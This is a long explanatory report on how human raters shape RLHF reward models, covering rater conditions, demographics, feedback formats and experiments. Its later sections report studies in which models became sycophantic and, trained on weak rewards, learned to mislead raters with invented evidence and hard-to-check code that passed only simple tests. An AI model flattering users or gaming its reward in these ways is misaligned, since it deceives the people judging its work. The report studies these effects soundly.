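OpenAI's contractors who audit other contractors follow unusually strict rules. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector because, according to their instructions, these tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. To spot AI use, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and work that arrives suspiciously fast. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, since this would make it easier to hide.

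Judging the overall pattern is sensible, because many people write with em dashes or work quickly. Even a fairly accurate auditor could accuse many innocent raters. Suppose a project has 10,000 raters, 1,000 of whom use AI, and auditors correctly suspect 80% of the AI users and wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. They would suspect 800 guilty raters and 450 innocent ones, so 36% of the suspects would be innocent. Keeping the reasons secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents an innocent rater from explaining, for instance, that they always write that way.

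It is unclear how many raters use AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which suggests a recurring problem but doesn't show what share of raters do it. People also post suspicious examples on Slack and ask colleagues whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. Those answers are weak evidence, because colleagues can be wrong and people mostly post examples that already look suspicious. Dismissals are equally weak evidence because they leave out raters who weren't caught.

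### Random and deliberately bad ratings

Some careless ratings involve no AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told 404 Media that they either paid no attention and chose at random or purposely chose the worst answer. They said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted their ratings mattered much because hundreds of others were rating the same prompts.

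The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of the damage. In the boiler example, a difference of 1 between the two letters' rewards meant that raters chose letter A about 73% of the time. If one rater in ten chose at random, A's share would fall to about 71%, and the best-fitting difference in reward would shrink to about 0.9. If one in ten instead chose whichever letter they thought worse, the share would fall to about 68% and the difference to about 0.8. Sabotage moves the share twice as far as random clicking, but A would still win in both cases, and it would take a majority of saboteurs to reverse the order.

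The contractor's doubts are therefore reasonable for a prompt that hundreds of people rate, but less so where one person judges each set of answers, as was usual for InstructGPT. If only a handful of raters can judge answers about Bangladeshi inheritance law, one bored rater could decide how the reward model scores answers on the whole subject. Close calls are also more vulnerable, because it takes fewer bad ratings to overturn a small honest majority.

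A developer can catch random clicking by including questions with known answers or by showing a rater the same pair twice. A rater who always picks the worse answer would fail the first test but pass the second, because their choices are consistent. The written criticisms in Project Lily may discourage this, since inventing three plausible faults in a good answer takes more work than clicking on a bad one, but they also give bored raters more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

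### What data workers report about their conditions

For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's Alphabet workers' branch and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Contracting firms employ these workers to train, test and maintain AI products for large technology companies. Not all of them rate chatbots. Kirn Gill II, for example, is a search quality rater who works on Google products.

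Three groups of findings bear on the quality of ratings.

- Time. Some workers receive an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately.
- Training. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training.
- Evaluation. The union and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics, along with time pressure and poor training, among the ways in which workers lack control over their work.

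The median wage was $15 an hour, less than a third of the rate reported for Project Lily, and the median paid week was 29 hours. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer.

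A random sample of 160 people would give the 87% figure a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is who took part, because data workers are scattered across many contracting firms and no public register exists from which to draw a random sample. People with a grievance or union ties may be more willing to complete such a survey. The union also campaigns for these workers' right to bargain collectively, so it has an interest in the results. Even if the true share without adequate training were half as large, it would be a serious problem for the companies that use these workers' ratings.

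### How deadlines, pay and monitoring could change a rating

Tight time limits discourage raters from checking facts. Suppose one answer to a tenant gives a legal deadline for repairs and another advises the tenant to look it up. Verifying the deadline might take ten minutes, so a rater with four minutes for the whole task will probably judge by tone and confidence instead, and the reward model will learn to score those qualities highly. Some raters appear to work much faster. The Meta contractor who reviewed thousands of chats a week gave no exact number, but 2,000 chats in a 40-hour week would leave 72 seconds for each.

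Pay rules can have the same effect without a formal deadline. If a firm pays $15 an hour but only for the estimated time, a task estimated at six minutes pays $1.50. A rater who takes 12 minutes to get it right earns $7.50 an hour. If waiting is unpaid and the next task might be an hour away, a rater also has good reason to accept a question about chemotherapy that they do not understand instead of passing it to someone who does.

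Monitoring also changes how raters behave, sometimes for the worse. A rater who knows that auditors distrust fast work can finish early and wait before submitting, which makes the timing data useless. One who fears being accused of using AI might deliberately write clumsier criticisms. Agreement checks can push raters to guess what a colleague would choose, particularly when the metrics are unclear and raters risk losing access to work. Their ratings would then look more consistent but record fewer honest disagreements.

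The Communications Workers of America argues that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems". This is plausible, but interviews and surveys cannot measure it. The union's survey supports the claim that workers feel rushed and poorly trained, but it cannot establish how often their ratings are wrong, because nobody compared them with correct answers.

A quarter of the surveyed workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. These figures matter for fairness, however good the ratings are. Better pay won't necessarily solve a developer's quality problems, since a rater on $50 an hour can be as bored as one on $15. One dismissed contractor told 404 Media that they had "felt no joy in the work". Paying for training and for the time that checking takes seems more likely to improve the ratings than raising the hourly rate while keeping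 the same deadlines.

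## Experiments on who rates: background, expertise and agreement

Careful, well-paid raters can still disagree because people want different things from a chatbot, so a developer that hired a different group might end up with a different model. Most research compares the ratings that different groups give. A few experiments also train a separate model on each group's ratings, which matters because a large gap between two groups' ratings may lead to only a small gap between the models.

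### How a reward model combines raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns when its training data comes from people with different preferences. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually part of this hidden context, because developers pool everyone's comparisons.

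They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs of answers picked uniformly at random.

This way of counting can overrule a majority. Suppose a chatbot writes three letters about the broken boiler. Letter A politely asks for a repair date, letter B also cites the landlord's legal duty, and letter C threatens to sue. A share p of raters like a gentle tone and rank A over B over C. The rest want a firm letter and rank B over C over A. With p at 0.55, the letters win these shares of their comparisons:

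| Letter | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

Letter B scores highest, although most raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards put B about 0.53 above A, so the reward model would predict that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. In general, if p is the share of raters who prefer A to B, A's average is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A overtakes B only when p exceeds two thirds.

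Choosing B makes some sense, since nobody ranks it last. But B wins only because the developer also showed raters letter C, which nobody ranks first. If raters had seen only A and B, A would have won. The answers that a model happens to generate can therefore determine which group of raters gets the answer it prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying, a known weakness of Borda elections. In the example, A would win if more than 35% of all raters, or nearly two thirds of those who like A best, pretended to prefer C to B. Contractors who judge random pairs have little reason to coordinate like this, but an organised group of users with a political aim might.

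A second problem is that a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant takes away one unit of benefit from each of them but gives each low-income student 20. Mentioning it would bring an average benefit of 3.2 units per student, yet answers that did so would lose 80% of comparisons.

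Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Meta's graded comparisons for Llama 2 captured some of the missing information. However, giving strong feelings more weight could let a small group with extreme views outvote everyone else.

### Ratings from 75 countries

These results are about hypothetical raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on how far real raters differ. The project recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The group included UK and US samples that roughly matched each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity.

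Participants first completed a survey about themselves and about how a chatbot should behave. They then had up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a topic people around them would disagree on. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what made a reply good. They collected 68,371 rated replies from 21 models across 8,011 conversations.

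In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot's values mattered, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Changing the raters is therefore more likely to affect answers on value-laden topics such as abortion than on practical ones such as spreadsheets.

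People with different backgrounds often asked similar questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly identical versions of "Does God exist?" Ratings still differed when people asked the same thing, so the differences did not arise only because groups use chatbots for different purposes.

The choice of raters also changed how the models ranked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings also shifted a lot between random samples of 100 people.

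They then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger representative groups mostly chose better models than smaller ones. In the US data, a group of 100 men tended to choose models that served the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. A group of 100 white participants did slightly better than a representative group on the population's average rating, but its choices left non-white participants worse off.

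No choice of raters could produce a single model that suits everyone. Even the most popular model in the US data was users' first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three random competitors.

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so total pay came to about £16,000. Collecting varied ratings is therefore cheap by the standards of AI development. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a later, much larger project that recruited 23,404 people at the same hourly rate to judge 28 models, with separate quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the UK and the US.

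PRISM has limits as evidence about training. Its participants skewed white, Western and educated, and they read replies of about 50 words or fewer from models available in 2023. More importantly, the researchers compared finished models and did not train any model on the ratings to see whether its behavior changed.

### Giving raters a real choice

A varied pool of raters is of little use if all the answers they compare reflect the same outlook. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose the best-written one, and the reward model gets no data on the preference for a religious reply.

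*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations. The researchers had selected some replies to represent opposite values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus individual autonomy.

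People within every country varied widely in their preferences, but the 21 models that the researchers tested gave a narrow range of replies. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned toward secular reasoning and individual autonomy, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included one with traditional values.

When the researchers asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They then tried to train models toward particular values, using prompts from PRISM. Training on ordinary replies barely changed the models. After training on the more varied replies, an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the original on the intended value around 70–90% of the time. The same AI judge had chosen the preferred replies for training,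 so the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference learnable, but not how much a particular group of people would change a model.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can check whether a disagreement comes from one careless rater or a real division of opinion.

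### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained models on the ratings they collected. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts. Participants used five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

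After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. They also estimated that conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they are not differences in points on the rating scale.

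The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven language models of different sizes. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on the study's toxicity measure than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, about seven times the difference between the two groups.

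Models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored about 0.05 lower on emotional awareness than models trained on liberal and white participants' ratings, even though conservative and Black participants had given the answers higher marks. A likely explanation is that when raters already find most answers warm enough, their ratings do little to train the model to give warmer ones.

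The judge may also have contributed to the results. Ali and colleagues scored the trained models with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, whose scores for emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of liberal and white raters. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but that would not rule out bias if the experts leaned the same way. The experiment is stronger evidence that group ratings changed the models than that one group's ratings improved them.

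People within each group also disagreed a good deal. The study measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that a rater is a conservative or a woman therefore helps little in predicting how that person will judge a particular answer.

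### Does a representative panel produce a better model?

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to balance groups rather than compare them. They borrowed sortition, the random selection of people within quotas, from citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age, then fine-tuned copies of one Llama model on different sets of PRISM comparisons.

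- The full pool supplied 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters.
- PRISM's own representative US sample supplied 9,541 comparisons from 230 raters.
- The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons from 145 raters.
- A reweighted version kept the full pool but gave each rater a weight equal to their chance of selection for the panel.

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about rules that a different group of Americans had proposed. The panel's model, with a tenth of the data, beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It also beat the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The reweighted model beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time.

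The small gain from reweighting casts doubt on whether representativeness was the main cause of the panel model's larger gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted training goal equals the average goal over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn, so representativeness should have helped both models by similar amounts. Much of the panel model's lead may have come from a lucky draw, since the researchers trained on only one panel. They also trained it on each comparison about 20 times, while they trained the full pool's model on each one twice. When they shortened the panel model's training, it stayed in first place with a slightly smaller lead.

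The nominally American panel had 145 members, but only 56 were in the US sample, and many of the rest were in the UK. For now, the experiment gives modest support for rebalancing a rater pool and a stronger reason to repeat the test with many panels and human judges.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested AI judges told to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a Black woman. A developer might use such judges to imitate missing groups and save money. The profiles shifted the judges' ratings, but often in the wrong direction. For politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the real group's difference from the average, about what chance would produce. A developer that relied on these judges would wrongly believe it had consulted the missing groups.

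### When three raters disagree

Even with a balanced pool of raters, a developer has to decide whether to discard conflicting judgements of the same answer, settle them by majority vote, or train on all of them.

Meta tested this while improving its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three raters independently choose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three raters agreed, another on every label, including conflicting ones, and a third on one randomly chosen label per pair. They measured how often each model predicted raters' choices on separate test pairs.

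| Training labels | Correct on one random rater's choices | Correct where all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The training methods did almost equally well. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave similar results. For this task, paying three people to judge every training pair would not have been worth the money. A single rater's mistakes appear to average out over many pairs.

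Agreement among raters was far more useful for testing. Training improved accuracy by about four percentage points on pairs where the raters were unanimous, but the improvement barely showed in a test against single raters. When three raters split two to one, even a perfect predictor of the majority will disagree with a randomly chosen rater a third of the time. A developer that tested only against single labels could wrongly conclude that its training had failed.

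A test that uses only unanimous pairs leaves out every question on which people differ, so a reward model could fail to reflect a minority's preferences at all and still score well. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

Ali and colleagues found much larger differences when they tried similar methods on toxicity ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on all ratings, by 0.229 when they averaged each answer's ratings, and by 0.158 when they used the majority vote. It fell by just 0.039 when they trained only on answers with full agreement. They conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety.

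Their result for full agreement also has a simpler explanation. Raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement threw away most of the data. The gap between averaging and majority vote is harder to explain this way, since both use one label per answer. If two people give an answer 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority label is 1, while the average is about 2.3 and rounds to 2. Averaging therefore partly reflects the third person's view. Meta's raters chose between two replies, which leaves less room for a label to reflect a minority view.

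A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their method detected this mixture without any record of which raters had judged what. They then scored each reply by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly dislike.

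They tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one on 25% of these prompts, while the more cautious version did so on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from about 68% to 66%. This is promising for safety, but on political questions the same caution would let a small hostile group block an answer that most people find useful.

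### Experts and crowd workers

None of these experiments trained one model on experts' ratings and another on crowd workers' ratings of the same answers. The closest evidence is the poor agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, which doesn't show who was right.

Whether a crowd can replace an expert depends partly on how likely each member is to be right. Suppose nine laypeople independently judge which of two letters states the correct legal deadline for repairs. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. But if the wrong letter sounds more authoritative and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and adding more laypeople would lower that figure further. Agreement among them would then be misleading, and a single housing lawyer would be a better judge than the whole group.

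Expertise can also come from experience. A physician is the right person to judge whether advice on fasting with diabetes is medically safe, but a patient who fasts for religious reasons may be better at judging whether anyone would follow it. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that people's circumstances can affect how well placed they are to define harm. It is sensible to have specialists check facts and serious risks, and to ask a broad pool of raters about tone, values and what counts as respectful.

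### Public input into the rules

A developer can also ask the public what the rules should be before anyone rates an answer. Anthropic did this in Collective Constitutional AI, where it applied its method of training on written principles to principles from the public. Sana and colleagues, who used the resulting rules for their test questions, report that about 1,000 US adults took part. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the project turned into a 75-clause constitution. For its collective alignment work in 2025, OpenAI also asked members of the public how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec.

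One reason for doing this is fairness, since developers' staff and a few dozen contractors have no special authority to decide how a chatbot should discuss religion with people in Brazil or India. Another is that outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, while the preferences in a reward model are hard to inspect. A few votes on a rule can also influence far more answers than the same number of ratings.

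One objection to letting the public vote on a chatbot's rules is that most voters lack the expertise to foresee how a rule about medical advice will work in an emergency, and averaging their opinions does not supply it. Physicians can draft such rules, and the public can still decide questions of value, such as how bluntly a chatbot should deliver bad news.

Another objection is that votes may produce inconsistent rules. Large majorities might approve both "always respect the user's choices" and "always discourage unhealthy behaviour", which conflict when somebody asks for help planning a crash diet. Somebody has to write the exceptions, and that person may have more influence than the voters. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so a typical participant judged only a small part of the list. Kirk and colleagues add that people deliberating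 in a group may reach different conclusions from people answering alone.

The objection from safety has some experimental support. Kirk and colleagues point out that people can prefer things that are bad for them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers trained models on people's preferences, and participants consistently preferred the new models, which wrote longer replies and did more to build a relationship with the user. The models also scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Even a perfectly representative panel of raters would not prevent this if most people enjoy flattery.

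Ali and colleagues argue that wider participation improves safety, and their toxicity results support this for offensive language. They did not test whether broad public input would stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Public votes are therefore better suited to setting defaults, such as tone or how a model handles contested topics, than to setting the few hard limits that protect people outside the conversation. Developers should also publish how much participants disagreed about each rule, since a rule that passed with 55% of the vote deserves less confidence than one that passed with 95%.

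## Experiments on how ratings are taken: format, time and help for raters

A developer can get different training data from the same raters by changing how they give feedback. A rater who reads two answers can pick the better one, score each of them, work through a checklist, write a criticism or correct the text. Each method records only part of what the rater thought. The result also depends on how much time the rater has and what they can look up.

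### What each format records

Suppose a chatbot writes two letters about the broken boiler. Letter A politely asks for a repair date. Letter B is longer and better written, but it wrongly states that the landlord must act within 24 hours. A rater who has to choose might pick B for its thoroughness. If the developer asks for scores out of five instead, the same rater might give both letters a 4 because each seems good enough on its own, and the data would show no preference. A rater using a checklist with a line for factual errors could put A ahead, provided they look up the deadline.

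| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which answer is better | How much better, why, and whether either is any good |
| Numerical score | How good each answer seems | The reasons, and small differences between answers with the same score |
| Rubric or checklist | Which listed criteria each answer meets | Anything that is not on the list |
| Written criticism | Faults, strengths and context in the rater's own words | Easy comparison between raters |
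| Edited answer | Which words to change, and what to put instead | How serious the original fault was |

Such conflicts also occur with real raters. In one case from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked two responses preferred the second because it was denser and found the first dull, but the responses' numerical scores did not match that ranking. The paper attributes these conflicts to the format. People who ranked responses tended to explain their choice by how the two differed, for example by saying that the loser was "a bit unnatural" beside the winner. A developer that combines scores and rankings in one dataset may be training on two slightly different standards.

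Raters seem to agree more when they compare outputs than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judged images in both ways. The researchers converted the scores into pairwise choices and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for converted scores. All five people agreed on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a choice had three options and a score had five. Five people answering at random would all agree about 1.2% of the time with three options and 0.16% with five. The study covered judgements of how images look, so it is only indirect evidence about text.

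Edits can also isolate the difference a model should learn from. Two ordinary answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy all at once, and a model trained on the rater's choice can learn from the wrong difference. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters marked the passages they disliked. The researchers then generated a chain of revisions, each fixing one passage, and trained models to prefer each version to the one before it. Even pairs that differed by a single fix produced better models than ordinary pairwise choices did. The evidence is limited, because four people compared seven models on 40 prompts, or about a dozen comparisons for each pair of models.

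Written criticism takes raters more time, but not necessarily much more. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a form on which specialists compare three responses, explain their judgement in words and indicate whether the question suits their expertise, all in under five minutes per question. The answer about expertise allows the developer to give less weight to a cardiologist's opinion on a skin complaint, which a bare preference would not.

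### Confident wording and length

The errors that take the most effort to check can have little effect on an overall score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error, while another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

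Raters using a checklist of faults did not judge each fault completely independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer beside the wrong prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the change of prompt did not make its claims less true. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and then fill in the details to match. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as a partial remedy.

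In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or very assertively. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate how many errors the answers actually contained. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

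Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences, was also more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, and the models, all now obsolete, differed in many other ways. But the bias is in the readers, so better models would not remove it, although they would make fewer errors for it to hide.

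Raters can favour length in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write long, lower-quality answers. A longer answer is more likely to include something useful, and it takes longer to check.

### Answers that agree with the user

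Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. They used GPT‑4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply the rater chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

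The researchers then wrote or generated replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used for Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, although for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% figure may therefore reflect higher scores for fuller answers. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by picking each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

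Crowd workers compared the same agreeing replies with corrections that included explanations. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no web access and were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so their errors are better evidence that false claims can be hard to spot than that people enjoy flattery.

The effects on training were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model only to select the best of several answers from another model, the selected answers repeated fewer mistakes. The reward model also selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers simply added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it was given.

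Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every fine-tuned checkpoint dropped some correct answers when the user objected, a behaviour largely absent before fine-tuning. When the objection named an alternative answer, most fine-tuned models gave up answers they strongly favoured as often as ones they only slightly favoured. The checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the result does not show that raters' preferences are the only cause.

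These tests measure whether an answer changes, not whether a person finds it sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found that it did not evaluate people's perceptions. Some users may see an unnecessary apology as ordinary politeness.

### Does training on approval make answers more accurate?

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model trained to please raters becomes more accurate or only more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare the model's actual accuracy with raters' verdicts.

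In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, but it was about 5,000 word fragments long, far too much to read in that time. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

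The 35 raters for the reading task came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. Nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

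The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This crude reward matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched one another.

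After training, raters approved more answers in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

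The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, raters gave more wrong verdicts than they would have by guessing at random.

Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the decline. After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

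Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled raters far less often. This suggests that the weak rewards were responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How far the result applies to current training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. During training, the software cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their usual length. GPT‑4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model therefore could not learn to find the right answer, and the reward models could not have recognised it, so persuasive writing was the main thing left to reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated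 the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with general preferences using a newer Llama model, let it reason step by step, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered.

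The rerun covered one of the three cases and involved no human raters, so it can't show whether people would accept more of the wrong answers that remained. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. Chandna and colleagues think this may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain that model.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater with no time to read it. The second argument is only partly convincing, because the raters in their study could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward models could not do.

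Wen and colleagues also used models with about seven billion weights and a single reward, while developers such as OpenAI now combine several signals, including tests of correctness. Passing a full set of tests for a program is much harder than passing only the two simplest. The warning applies most directly to work that can't be tested this way, such as a long legal analysis that a rater skims, where higher approval is poor evidence of higher accuracy. The developer's own staff may miss the problem in spot checks because they can be misled in the same way.

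### More time and AI-written criticism

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, but the best available evidence suggests that giving raters more time is not enough on its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still missed many bugs, partly because they wrote short reviews and partly because they did not know the relevant software libraries.

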